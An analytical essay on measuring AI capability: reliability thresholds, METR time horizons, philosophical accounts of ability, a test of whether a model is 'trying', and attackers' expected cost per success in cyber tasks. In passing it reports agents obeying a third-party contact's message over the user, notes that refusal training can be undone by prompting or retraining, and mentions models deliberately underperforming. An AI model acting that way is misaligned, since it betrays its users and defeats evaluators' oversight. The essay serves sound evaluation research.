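Ceilings and floors can help explain why a model's score falls. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) gave models everyday tasks in simulated apps, such as changing the password on a payment account. They repeated the tasks with up to four complications, including a message from a contact who wants something different from what the user wants and a tool that fails without showing whether the action went through. Thirteen of the models made four attempts at each version.

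Lia and Dipta treat the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in four attempts as its ceiling and the share it solves every time as its floor. A lower ceiling indicates a loss of capability, while a wider gap between ceiling and floor indicates a loss of reliability. They illustrate this with an invented model that always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth. Its average then falls to 60%, which can happen in several ways:

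| Change | Average | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the complications | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| It solves fewer tasks, but always solves those | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| It still solves nine tasks, but none every time | 60% | 0% | 90% |
| It solves fewer tasks, and some only sometimes | 60% | 30% | 80% |

In the real tests, the strongest models resembled the last row. GPT-5.6 Sol's average fell from 92.5% to 29.5% with all the complications present. Its ceiling fell from 96% to 44%, and the gap between ceiling and floor grew from 9 to 27 points. By this measure, all 13 models lost more capability than reliability. For 12 of them, the best of four attempts with the complications was worse than a single attempt without them, so more attempts would not make up for the loss.

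I doubt that all of the fall in the ceiling is a loss of capability. A model with a 0.1 chance of success on a task will fail four attempts in a row 66% of the time, and the task will then count as one it cannot do. More importantly, the most damaging complication was the message from someone other than the user, and models that read such a message often did what the sender asked. A model that sets the password a contact suggested can clearly set a password, so its mistake was about whose instructions to follow.

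### How METR's time horizons depend on the threshold

METR's time horizons, probably the best-known measure of AI progress, show the effect of the threshold. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as the human working time rises. METR's usual figure, the 50% horizon, is the human working time at which this curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the time at which it crosses 80%.

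On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, which newer models have since exceeded. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* notes that this was the highest score recorded at the time. The model's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, slightly shorter than the 32 minutes METR gave an older model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. By these estimates, Opus 4.5 can do a two-hour task if capability requires a 50% success rate, but not if it requires 80%.

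The estimates are rough. The upper end of METR's range for the 50% horizon was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to a shortage of long tasks. METR (2026) later expanded the task set from 170 to 228 and raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This changed the estimates, so a 50% horizon from one set should not be compared with an 80% horizon from the other.

The choice of success threshold affects the measured rate of progress much less than the length of the horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR found that the 50% horizon was doubling every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days, although models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. METR did not have enough data to measure horizons confidently at thresholds such as 95%.

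### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for the gap between the two horizons. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposes that a model has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time, and that one failure ruins the whole task. The model then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom. If its 50% horizon is *T*₅₀, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

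*S*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t*/*T*₅₀)

To find the 80% horizon, set *S*(*t*) to 0.8 and take logarithms:

*T*₈₀ / *T*₅₀ = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. The model also explains why the two horizons grow at the same rate, since halving the chance of failure per minute doubles both. It also explains why a system that can do a day's work can't do two days' work by repeating the process. If it has a 50% chance of getting through one day, it has only a 25% chance of getting through two.

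| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's model | 80% horizon from METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |

The prediction is close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, but more than three times too high for Opus 4.5. METR generally finds a four- to sixfold gap, which is also larger than the threefold gap Ord's model predicts.

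In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord changed his mind and accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. Hamilton's curve allows the chance of failure per minute to rise or fall during a task, and for every model it appeared to fall. With a typical value from Hamilton's fits, the 80% horizon would be about 0.15 times the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5, that would be 44 minutes, which is closer to METR's figure but still too high. Ord said that Opus 4.5's results puzzled him.

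These curves differ most at high thresholds. Ord notes that Hamilton's curve gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and that one can't tell from the data which is right. For Opus 4.5, a constant chance of failure would give a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while METR's type of curve, drawn through the two published horizons, would give about seven seconds. Neither number is a measurement. This is a problem for the reliability view, because the evidence is weakest at the thresholds most relevant to unsupervised work.

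### What an 80% horizon leaves out

A gap wider than Ord predicted may arise because some tasks are harder than others that take people the same time, even if the chance of failure is constant within every task. Suppose that half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and that a model has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance of getting through each hour of a hard one. Its average success rate is 50% on one-hour tasks. On two-hour tasks it is 41%, compared with the 25% that a single half-life would give. The 80% horizon is about 0.21 of the 50% horizon instead of 0.32.

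Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's cannot rule it out, and that repeated runs of the same tasks can help. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the model either succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of the sets of repeated runs. If the outcomes had not depended on how hard each particular task was, the figure would have been only about 60%. Using the repeated runs, Zhao found no evidence that the chance of failure falls during a task, and some evidence that it rises for the strongest models, though both results depend on assumptions that the data cannot confirm.

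Other tests have had mixed results. *Beyond Pass@1*, a 2026 paper on long tasks (not the RLVR paper of the same title in the previous section), found that success often fell faster than a constant chance of failure would predict. One model solved 76% of short tasks. With a constant chance of failure, it would have solved 33% of tasks four times as long, but it solved 22%. The paper suggests that agents tend to persist in early mistakes. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found that Ord's curve and METR's ranked models similarly on a set of mathematical programming puzzles.

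The high rate of unanimous runs also changes what an 80% horizon means. Opus 4.5's 27-minute figure could mean that the model fails one attempt in five at any given 27-minute task, or that it always succeeds on four-fifths of such tasks and always fails on the rest. Overall, METR's data are closer to the second case. Zhao cites another analysis, of the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of succeeding in four runs out of four. On average, this length was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, a model would need an 84% success rate to manage four in a row half the time, so the four-run length would be shorter even than the 80% horizon.

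This is better for users than the horizons suggest, because someone who gives a model the same kind of task every week can find out whether the model does it reliably. It also means that a second attempt is less likely to succeed after the first has failed.

### When one success is enough to do harm

The most serious objection to the reliability view is that it can understate the risk from dangerous tasks. At a threshold of 80%, neither the April nor the May version of Mythos Preview counts as capable of completing The Last Ones. Yet the April record gives a pass@3 of 0.71, so an attacker who could make three independent attempts at a similar network would probably take it over. An evaluator who waited for reliable success would declare the model safe just as attackers were starting to succeed with it.

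Defenders of the view can reply that the threshold should depend on the stakes. Ord observes that useful work may require a success rate of 80%, 99% or even 99.9999%, depending on the task. If the threshold can vary this way, it can also be low for cyberattacks, and a 1% success rate might be enough to say that a model can break into a network.

I think the reply is right about what people should do, but high stakes alone don't determine whether the threshold should be higher or lower. That depends on how much harm successes and failures do to the people involved. Lives are at stake with both a surgeon and a bomb-maker, yet we would set a very high threshold for the surgeon and a very low one for the bomb-maker. This is because a failed operation can kill the patient, while a failed bomb usually leaves everyone else unharmed and the bomb-maker may be free to try again.

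The reply also has the awkward consequence that, if the threshold depends on who is asking, the same model can complete The Last Ones when a regulator asks and can't when a company wants to hire it to test its own defences. Some words do work like this, as when a person is tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player. But a dispute about whether a model is dangerous then becomes hard to tell apart from a dispute about which threshold to use. It would be clearer to report the success rate for each task and let the regulator and the company each apply their own threshold. The drawback is that reliability would then be part of deciding what to do about a model, and would no longer be a condition for saying that it has the capability.

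## The view that a capability is what would happen if the model tried again

Success rates and reliability thresholds count every failure the same way, whether the model spent hours attacking a network and got stuck or immediately refused to help with hacking. Getting stuck is some evidence that the model cannot do the task, but a refusal shows very little about what would have happened if the model had tried.

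According to the conditional analysis of ability, a model can do a task when it would succeed if it tried, so a refusal does not count against it. An evaluator has to set aside the runs in which the model did not try and work out what would have happened if it had. Such an imagined run is called a counterfactual retry. It did not take place but could have, and it differs from an actual attempt only in stated respects. Philosophers developed the conditional analysis for people, and found most of its weak points, long before anyone applied it to language models.

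### From Moore to Austin's putt

In *Agents' Abilities*, Jaster (2020) traces the analysis to a debate about free will. If the laws of nature and the state of the world determine everything people do, it seems nobody could ever have acted differently. G. E. Moore replied in 1912 that a person could have acted differently if she would have done so had she chosen to. This can be true even if it was already certain that she would not choose to. David Hume had suggested something similar in 1748, and many later philosophers wrote of trying instead of choosing.

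*Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan, 2016) uses a child playing darts to show why ability takes more than possibility. Susie rarely hits the board at all, but she says that she can hit the bullseye on her next throw. Nothing about her or her surroundings rules out a bullseye, so it is possible, but it is not clearly true that she can hit it. It is also not clearly true that she would hit it if she tried, so the conditional analysis gives the right result. The analysis also correctly implies that Susie can say a sentence of philosophy she would never think of saying, because she would say it if she tried. An act may be improbable because it is difficult or because the agent has no reason to attempt it, and only difficulty counts against ability.

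In the 1950s J. L. Austin raised a problem for the conditional analysis with the example of a skilled golfer who misses an easy putt. On a standard theory of conditionals, we find what would happen if someone tried by considering the possible situations in which he tries and picking the one most like the actual situation. The golfer did try, so the situation we pick is the actual one, and in it he misses. The analysis then implies that he could not have holed the putt, but anyone who knows how well he plays would say that he could have.

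Keith Lehrer found a problem in the other direction in 1968. Someone offers red candy to a man whose phobia of it is so severe that nothing could get him to take a piece. He seems unable to take one. But in the most similar situation in which he tries, he doesn't have the phobia, and he succeeds. Similarly, a man in a coma can't take a walk, but if he tried to, he would be conscious, and so he would walk.

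Both problems also arise with AI models. Each of Mythos Preview's seven failures on The Last Ones may be like the missed putt, if the model tried and failed at something it can do. A model trained to refuse every request of a certain kind is more like the man with the phobia.

### Available actions and enough situations

Mandelkern and colleagues deal with both problems by adding a step. On their "act conditional analysis", a person can do something if there is an action available to her and she would do that thing if she tried the action. In their version of Austin's example, a gust of wind carries a golfer's shot off course. He was able to make the shot, because he could have aimed further right and the ball would then have reached the green. The man with the phobia can't take a candy, because taking one is not an action available to him.

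Much then depends on which actions count as available, which Mandelkern and colleagues tie partly to what the person knows. Suppose that one of a hundred buttons in a falling aircraft turns on the autopilot and Lizzie does not know which. She can press any of them, including the right one. But if the crew asked whether anyone could turn on the autopilot, she would mislead them by saying that she could. A bystander who knew the right button might still say, truly, that Lizzie could turn on the autopilot just by pressing it. The same ambiguity arises when a language model produces a hundred answers, only one of them right, for a user who has no answer key.

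Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, argues that this repair does not escape Lehrer's problem. Another approach treats an ability as a disposition to succeed when trying, much as fragility is a disposition to break when struck. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, find that this approach has some of the same difficulties.

For general abilities, Mandelkern and colleagues require that such an action be available in a suitable proportion of normal situations. That proportion depends on the task. For a difficult three-point shot by the basketball player Stephen Curry, succeeding half the time may be enough.

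Jaster proposes that having an ability means succeeding in a sufficient proportion of the relevant possible situations. She thinks neither a single conditional nor a bare possibility can capture what an ability is. On her account, Austin's missed putt is compatible with his having the ability to hole it, since the miss is only one situation among many.

This approach is easier to apply to language models than to golfers. Nobody can replay a putt, but an evaluator can restore the same prompt and environment, draw new random numbers and run the model again. She can then estimate the proportion of successes. That proportion is very close to the success rate that the reliability view relies on, and "sufficient" leaves the threshold open just as "reliable" does. The conditional analysis mainly adds a restriction on which runs are counted.

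### Whether one success proves an ability

Austin's golfer had an ability and failed. The opposite case, succeeding without having the ability, matters more for interpreting a record with only a few successes, and philosophers disagree about whether it is possible.

*Abilities and Success* (Boylan, 2019) first gives reasons to think that success does entail ability. If a terrible darts player hits the bullseye by a fluke, it is hard to deny afterwards that he was able to hit it on that throw. It also sounds incoherent for a player to say that he can't hit the bullseye on the next throw but will.

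Boylan's counterexample builds on one by the philosopher Anthony Kenny. A darts player always hits the board, but he often hits the bottom half when he aims for the top, and the top when he aims for the bottom. He knows that his next dart will land in one half or the other. If success entailed ability, then either he can hit the top on this throw or he can hit the bottom, and neither seems true. Dividing the board into a million regions makes the result even less plausible. The dart will land in one of them, so there would have to be some tiny region that this unskilled player can hit.

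Boylan's solution is that a claim about ability may be neither true nor false while the outcome is still open. "He can hit the bullseye on this throw" is true if some action available to him settles that he will hit it, and false if every available action settles that he won't. Otherwise it is indeterminate, as when a bad player is about to throw. Once he has hit the bullseye, the outcome is no longer open, and it is true that he was able to hit it on that throw.

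This fits the way people talk, but it is of limited use to an evaluator. If the outcome of a model's next run is open, then "it can finish on its next attempt" is indeterminate both when its chance of success is 1% and when it is 99%. A claim made afterwards may concern only the run that succeeded. Boylan and Schultheis, in *Actuality Entailments and the Conditional Analysis*, observe that on one reading "Luc was able to lift the suitcase last night" implies that he lifted it, and argue that it also presupposes that he tried. "Mythos Preview was able to finish The Last Ones" can likewise report only what happened in three runs, without implying that the model has a general ability.

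### Three requirements for a model's capability

Harding and Sharadin apply the conditional idea to language models without taking sides in these disputes about people. They argue for it from three requirements that any account of a model's capabilities should meet. Their running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries.

Reliability comes first. One correctly judged vase shows little about Kevin, just as one lucky output shows little about UNIFORM, the random text generator, so the evidence has to come from a range of vases.

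The second requirement is to distinguish competence from performance. Kevin makes more mistakes in a badly lit room, but he does not lose his ability. For a language model, the equivalents of lighting are the prompt, the sampling settings and even the way text is split into tokens. Changing any of these can change a model's score without changing its parameters. Harding and Sharadin treat all of these as context, and say that the capability stays the same when they change.

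On an account that met only these two requirements, a model can do a task if there is some context in which it reliably succeeds. Harding and Sharadin think that most people who work on machine learning hold this view without stating it. They reject it because it fails their third requirement, non-coincidence. Kevin might judge every vase correctly because he has memorised which ones are forgeries, or because he sorts them by condition and the forgeries in that collection happen to be the most worn. In both cases, he would be unable to detect forgeries in general.

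Models have both relied on shortcuts and memorised test items. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, but researchers found that three simple shortcuts explained most of its success. One was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. BERT did worse on examples the researchers built to defeat these shortcuts. GPT-4 had largely memorised a set of cause-and-effect pairs that researchers used to test causal reasoning.

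### The definition and the test for trying

Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, a model can do a task if there is some context in which the following conditional reliably holds across different instances of the task: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it was directed at the task, then the output succeeds.

They call an output "trying" when it meets the first half of this conditional. They don't claim that the model has a will or intentions, and they say the choice of word doesn't matter. It matters whether "it was adding the numbers" explains an answer better than "it was copying" or "it was answering at random".

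A good explanation lets people predict what would have happened if things had been different. Harding and Sharadin therefore propose a test that consists of changing the input. An output counts as directed at the task if two conditions hold:

1. The output changes when the evaluator makes a change to the input that is relevant to the task.
2. The output stays the same when the evaluator makes a change that is irrelevant to the task.

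Suppose a model is asked "What is 23 + 34?" and answers 57. Replacing 23 with 24 is a relevant change, so a model that is adding should give a different answer. Replacing "+" with "plus" is irrelevant, so the answer should still be 57.

Suppose the user first tells the model to output 57 whatever the question. It answers 57, which is correct, but nobody would take this as evidence that it can add. In another version, the user tells it to output a random number between 50 and 60, and it happens to output 57.

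| Instruction before the sum | Answer after 23 becomes 24 | Answer after "+" becomes "plus" | Trying to add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| Output 57 whatever the question | 57 | 57 | No |
| Output a random number from 50 to 60 | Random | Random | No |

The model that follows the order to output 57 fails the first condition, because its answer does not change when the numbers do. The model that picks at random fails the second, because its answer will probably change with the wording. An evaluator can also directly test whether a model is only repeating the number in the instruction by changing that number to 61. If it is, its answer should change to 61 too.

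An output can pass without being correct. If a model never carried digits, its answers would still change with the numbers but not with the wording, so the model would count as trying to add and failing.

Testing one change that should alter the answer and one that should not is rarely enough. Suppose a model answers every sum by copying the first number. Its answer changes when the first number goes from 23 to 24 and stays the same when "+" becomes "plus", so it passes both tests. It fails only when someone changes the second number. Harding and Sharadin's general rule is that an evaluator can rule out another explanation only by finding a change for which the two explanations predict different outputs. She therefore has to think of the other explanation first.

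### The five-step protocol

From the definition and the test, Harding and Sharadin derive a procedure for evaluating a model:

1. Decide what counts as success at the task, and write many instances of it.
2. Choose several contexts, and carry out the next two steps in each.
3. Run the model on every instance.
4. Discard every output that is not a try, using a test chosen in advance.
5. If there is a context in which the model reliably succeeds on the remaining outputs, conclude that it can do the task. If there is none, conclude that it can't.

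Choosing the test in advance is important in the fourth step because an evaluator who already knows which runs failed could decide that they were not really tries. Any model with at least one success would then have a perfect record.

The procedure separates how often a model tries a task from how likely its tries are to succeed, which a plain success rate combines. Worked examples in a prompt can help by making clear which task the model should try. Asking the model to reason step by step makes its tries more likely to succeed. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mostly makes it try less often. Harding and Sharadin think that for most harmful tasks such training leaves the conditional unchanged, partly because the right prompt or a little further training can often undo the refusals.

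Harding and Sharadin treat content filters in a similar way. Suppose a company filters its model's output so that no harmful answer reaches a user. The model keeps its general ability to produce such answers but lacks the ability as deployed. They compare this with a vase in bubble wrap. Its owner can break vases, but he can't break this one until he removes the wrapping.

### Sixty refusals and thirty successes

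Some invented numbers show how far this approach can depart from pass@k. Suppose an evaluator runs a model 100 times on one task. It refuses 60 times, and it succeeds in 30 of the other 40 runs. If all 40 of those runs were tries, its success rate is 30% overall and 75% among tries. Treating these rates as exact gives the following figures:

| Measure | All 100 runs | The 40 tries |
|---|---|---|
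| Success rate | 30% | 75% |
| pass@3 | 66% | 98% |
| pass^3 | 3% | 42% |

The 66% figure is the right one for someone who will send the same prompt three times and accept whatever comes back, while the 98% figure is relevant to someone who can prevent the refusals.

A second model that never refuses but succeeds in only 30 runs out of 100 would have the same pass@k as the first model for every *k*. On the conditional analysis, the first model is much more capable, and a new prompt that reduced its refusals would make the difference obvious. If the first model refused only 10 times in 100 and still succeeded in three-quarters of its tries, its overall success rate would rise to 67.5%. Reducing refusals could not help the second model, because it already tries every time.

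That prediction assumes that the model would do as well in the 60 runs it refused as in the 40 it tried. The record does not support this assumption. If the model had tried in those 60 runs too, its overall success rate could have been anywhere from 30%, if it had failed every time, to 90%, if it had succeeded every time. The definition covers what would have happened in the refused runs, but the 75% was measured only on the runs in which the model tried.

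The difference could be large if the 100 runs covered different tasks. A model might refuse the most dangerous requests, and these might also be the most difficult, so 75% would be far too high an estimate of its success rate on them. The best remedy is to find a prompt that gets the model to try the tasks it refused, and measure its success on those.

Setting refusals aside probably doesn't change Mythos Preview's April record. The model completed about 18 steps on average in the seven failed runs, so it was evidently attacking the network in at least most of them. If it tried in all ten runs, its success rate among tries is still 30%. Harding and Sharadin set no numerical threshold for reliability in their conditional analysis, so anyone who adopts it still has to decide whether 30% is enough.

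### Testing a model that gives different answers

Harding and Sharadin's test for trying compares one output with another. This works if the model always gives the same answer to the same input, but a model that samples its tokens does not. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model which really is adding gives these answers when an evaluator runs each prompt many times:

| Answer | "What is 23 + 34?" | "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" | "What is 24 + 34?" |
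|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 6% | 8% | 0% |
| 48 | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| 56 | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| 57 | 90% | 88% | 4% |
| 58 | 0% | 0% | 91% |

If the evaluator draws one answer to each of the first two prompts, the answers will differ about 20% of the time. When they differ, she would conclude that the model is not trying to add, even though the new wording has almost no effect on the model.

The solution is to compare the two distributions of answers. A convenient measure is the total variation distance. If *P*(*y*) and *Q*(*y*) are the probabilities of answer *y* before and after the change, the distance is

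*d*(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ |*P*(*y*) − *Q*(*y*)|

where the sum runs over all the possible answers. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answers in common. In the example, rewording the question gives a distance of 0.02, while changing 23 to 24 gives a distance of 0.96. The two conditions of the test then become requirements that *d* be large for relevant changes and close to 0 for irrelevant ones. Because two batches of answers to the same prompt will also differ a little by chance, the evaluator needs to know how large that difference usually is before she reads anything into a small distance.

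The model that picks a random number from 50 to 60 fails this version of the test for a better reason. Its distribution is the same after any change to the question, so it passes the second condition and fails the first. Its answers don't depend on the sum, so they are no evidence that it can add. The original test can also pass such a model by chance. If all eleven numbers are equally likely, there is about an 8% chance that its answer will change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when "+" becomes "plus".

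But comparing distributions shows only that some of a model's outputs are directed at the task, and the fourth step of the protocol requires a verdict on each output. If the model in the table refused 60% of the time under every prompt, changing 23 to 24 would give a distance of about 0.38. The evaluator could conclude that some outputs respond to the sum, but she would have to read the outputs to find out which. This is usually easy with refusals but much harder with a run that looks like a half-hearted attempt. A model that deliberately does badly is a further problem because its failures may look like honest ones.

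Long tasks also need a different comparison. No two attacks on a network consist of the same commands, so an evaluator could compare what the attacks achieve. On The Last Ones, she might move the protected database to another machine, a relevant change, and separately rename all the machines, an irrelevant one. A model trying to reach the database should head for its new location in the first case and carry on much as before in the second. She would still have to decide which features of a run to compare, and some tasks may not allow any irrelevant changes. Harding and Sharadin mention translation, where almost any change to the input changes what the model has to translate.

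They present the test as one way, among others, to find out whether a model is trying. It is a test of behaviour, so it can't distinguish two abilities that would produce the same outputs in every context. They suggest that evaluators may sometimes have to look inside the model and intervene on how it represents its input.

### Contexts that supply the answer

The definition requires only that the conditional reliably hold in at least one context. Harding and Sharadin are deliberately generous to the model here. They argue that giving every model the same prompt is unfair, because a prompt that suits one may hinder another. Evaluators should therefore find the best context for each model.

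But the best context might be one that solves the task for the model. Harding and Sharadin count any rule that turns a task into an input as a prompting strategy. One such rule would add the two numbers and write the total at the end of the question as a hint. A model that only copied the hint would get every sum right.

Harding and Sharadin reply that a model which repeats information from the prompt is not trying to add, so the conditional excludes those outputs. This is correct, but the test will detect the copying only if the evaluator makes the right changes. If she replaces 23 with 24 and updates the hint by the same rule, the hint and the answer both change from 57 to 58. If she rewords the question, both stay the same, so the model passes in either case. To expose the copying, she has to change the sum and leave the old hint in place. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that excluding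 such contexts takes work, especially when a developer keeps its training data secret and outsiders can't check what a model has memorised.

In practice, help is often partial. A prompt might list all 32 steps of The Last Ones, warn that one server has a weak password, or give general advice to look for reused passwords. A model that finishes the range with the complete list has shown that it can follow detailed instructions, but not that it can plan the attack. When defining the task, the evaluator has to decide how much help is too much, because changing the input will not determine this.

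Searching through many contexts also makes it more likely that the model will do well in one of them by luck. Suppose a model's success rate is exactly 30% on every prompt, and an evaluator tries 1,000 prompts with ten runs each. There is about an 80% chance that at least one prompt will produce eight or more successes. If the evaluator reported only that prompt, the model would seem reliable in that context. The evaluator could guard against this by running that prompt again and counting only the new runs.

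The protocol can give good evidence that a model has a capability, but it is harder to show that a model lacks one. According to the fifth step, a model can't do a task if there is no context in which it reliably succeeds, but no evaluator can try every context. A model that fails with fifty prompts might succeed with the fifty-first. The strength of the evidence that a model lacks a capability therefore depends on how thoroughly the evaluator searched for a context in which it reliably succeeds.

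### Models that rarely or never try

Discarding refusals can leave very little evidence. If a model refuses 97 times in 100 and succeeds in the other three runs, its success rate among tries is 100%. A model that succeeds in only half its tries would still have a one in eight chance of succeeding in all three. Harding and Sharadin say that confidence in a result should depend on how many outputs remain after the fourth step. When a model tries only a narrow range of tasks, they advise particular caution and suggest relying more on evidence from inside the model.

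Lehrer's problem reappears when a model never tries. Harding and Sharadin imagine training that works so well that no prompt could get the model to try to produce hate speech. It would be natural to say that the training had removed the ability. But it might still be true that the model would produce hate speech if it tried, and the definition would then imply that it still had the ability. They admit that this is a problem, though they are unsure whether the conditional would be definitely true or false, given how little they mean by "trying".

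They suggest that they could solve it by adopting the amendment from Mandelkern and colleagues. The model would then have the ability only if trying some action available to it would typically lead to hate speech. They propose measuring an action's availability to a language model by the total probability of all the outputs that would count as performing it. After perfect training, this probability would be zero or close to it.

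The amendment brings back a difficulty from the one-success view, because somebody would have to decide how unlikely trying can be and still count as available. The answer could also change with the prompt. In the invented record of 100 runs, trying has a probability of about 40% and is clearly available, but real safety training might reduce that to one in a thousand or one in a million. Harding and Sharadin suggest a way to avoid relying on this probability alone. If a small amount of further training makes a model succeed at a task, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability, and the computing power required could measure how hard the ability is to bring out.

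A more radical option is to stop asking whether the model tries. *Ability vs. control* (Mandelkern, 2024) lists two ways a conditional analysis can handle things that are not agents. One is to replace trying with a broader set of test conditions, which would cover more cases but might yield fewer definite predictions. The other is to attribute the trying to someone else. For example, according to Mandelkern and colleagues, saying that an elevator can carry 3,000 pounds means roughly that a normal operator could load it with that weight, press the button and get it to go up.

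For a language model, this would make a capability depend on what normal users could get the model to do. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what people can do with it. They point out that even if a model can't create malware, inexperienced programmers might be able to create it using the model. The programmers could supply the parts that the model gets wrong, and how often they succeeded would depend on their skill and persistence as well as on the model.

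## The view that a dangerous capability depends on who is trying and what attempts cost

What people can do with a model also depends on how many attempts they can make. On this view, an evaluator can't say whether a model has a dangerous capability without specifying who would use it, what each attempt would cost them and what would happen to them if it failed.

### Expected cost per success

Irregular's December 2025 article *When Success Rates Mislead* argues for measuring *expected cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Irregular argues that a 1% success rate can be more dangerous than it sounds, because an attacker who pays $1 per attempt can expect to succeed after spending about $100.

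Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, had already proposed the same ratio for ordinary tasks such as arithmetic and competition mathematics. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the average number of attempts needed for one success is 1/*p*. If each attempt costs *c*, the expected cost is therefore

*c* / *p*

Irregular reports results for one leading model on two of its cyber challenges. In the first, the model had to exploit a program that used a cryptographic scheme incorrectly. In the second, it had to move between machines on a network and exploit a publicly known flaw.

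| | Cryptographic flaw | Moving through a network |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1.7% | 4.16% |
| Average cost of a run | $3.81 | $40.18 |
| Average cost of a successful run | $2.87 | $7.15 |
| Expected cost per success | $224 | $965 |

Many criminals could afford either sum, so Irregular concludes that evaluators should treat such challenges as "practically solved".

Irregular sells evaluations, so it benefits if its customers come to believe they need longer tests with more runs. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes it as a testing lab that works closely with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments. Outsiders can easily check the division but can't rerun the challenges, which are private.

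Irregular also doesn't say how many runs it made. One success in 24 runs would give a rate of 4.16%. If that was the result, a second success would have cut the expected cost to about $480, and with no successes Irregular couldn't have calculated an expected cost.

### What the average leaves out

An attacker who sets aside $224 for the cryptographic challenge can afford 58 runs, and has a 37% chance of getting nothing for the money. Setting pass@k to 0.95 gives the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one success:

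*k* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 1.7%, this comes to about 175 runs, or roughly $670. An attacker who accepts an even chance needs only 41 runs, or about $156. For the network challenge, the same target takes 71 runs, or about $2,850, and an even chance takes 17 runs, or about $680.

These figures assume that every target is equally difficult. If the model instead succeeded 3.4% of the time against half of all companies and never against the other half, its average success rate would still be 1.7%, and a criminal who attacked a different company each time would still pay about $224 per success. But someone who wanted to get into one particular company would have only about a 50% chance of succeeding in 175 runs, because the model may be unable to break into that company.

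Results on ordinary tasks show that a model's average success rate can be a poor guide to what repeated attempts will achieve. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. If the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved about 96% of them at least once. The expected figure based on the model's actual success rate for each problem was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

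Expected cost per success differs from the cost of a successful run because it includes the failed runs, which also have to be paid for. A successful run stops when the model reaches its goal, while a failed one continues until it hits a limit, so Irregular's successful runs were cheaper than average. Anthropic's search for software flaws with Mythos Preview shows the difference. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), the run that found one widely discussed flaw in the OpenBSD operating system cost under $50, but it was one of about a thousand runs that together cost under $20,000. Those runs also produced several dozen other findings. If "several dozen" means 24 to 48, the cost was at most about $420 to $830 per finding, not counting the cost of checking which findings were real and important.

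### How long to let an attempt run

The cost of a success depends on when the attacker gives up on each attempt. Irregular's successful network run cost only $7.15. If it was the only success in 24 runs, an attacker who stopped every run at $8 would have paid at most $191 for it instead of $965. An attacker wouldn't know in advance that $8 was enough, but could look for a good limit by experimenting on similar systems.

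UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which covers joint work with Irregular, calculates the cost per success at different limits on each run. When the limit is very low, almost every run ends too early, so each success is expensive. The cost falls as the limit rises, then climbs again because the extra money mostly extends runs that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests using the lowest cost per success to avoid overstating the cost of a success.

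The best token limit for an attempt depends on the attacker, and isn't always the one that uses the fewest tokens per success. AISI says that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. If each attempt ran to its limit, short attempts would use 40 million tokens per success and long ones about 167 million. Short attempts would therefore suit a criminal with many targets, but a spy with one chance would do better with a long attempt, which is six times as likely to succeed.

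More spending doesn't always help. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) tests whether models can find flaws in the business rules of real software, such as a rule that lets the wrong person approve a payment. Its main test limits each attempt to 20 minutes and $5. In another 139 attempts with higher limits, the models succeeded eight times, and five of those successes stayed within the original limits. Seven of the ten tasks remained unsolved. Irregular asks evaluators to state how much they spent on any task that no run solved, because giving up after $2 is very different from giving up after $10,000.

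### When an attacker can try again

Irregular argues that its measure is most useful when attackers can choose among many targets, retry after a failure and escape punishment. Defenders often struggle to tell real attacks from harmless traffic and failed attempts, which makes retrying safer for the attacker. An extortion gang looking for any company with weak security is in roughly this position.

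The measure is much less useful for a government agency that wants to enter one closely watched system. A failed attempt might cause a diplomatic crisis or lead the defenders to repair the flaw, so the agency needs a high chance of success in very few attempts. It cares little whether each attempt costs $4 or $40.

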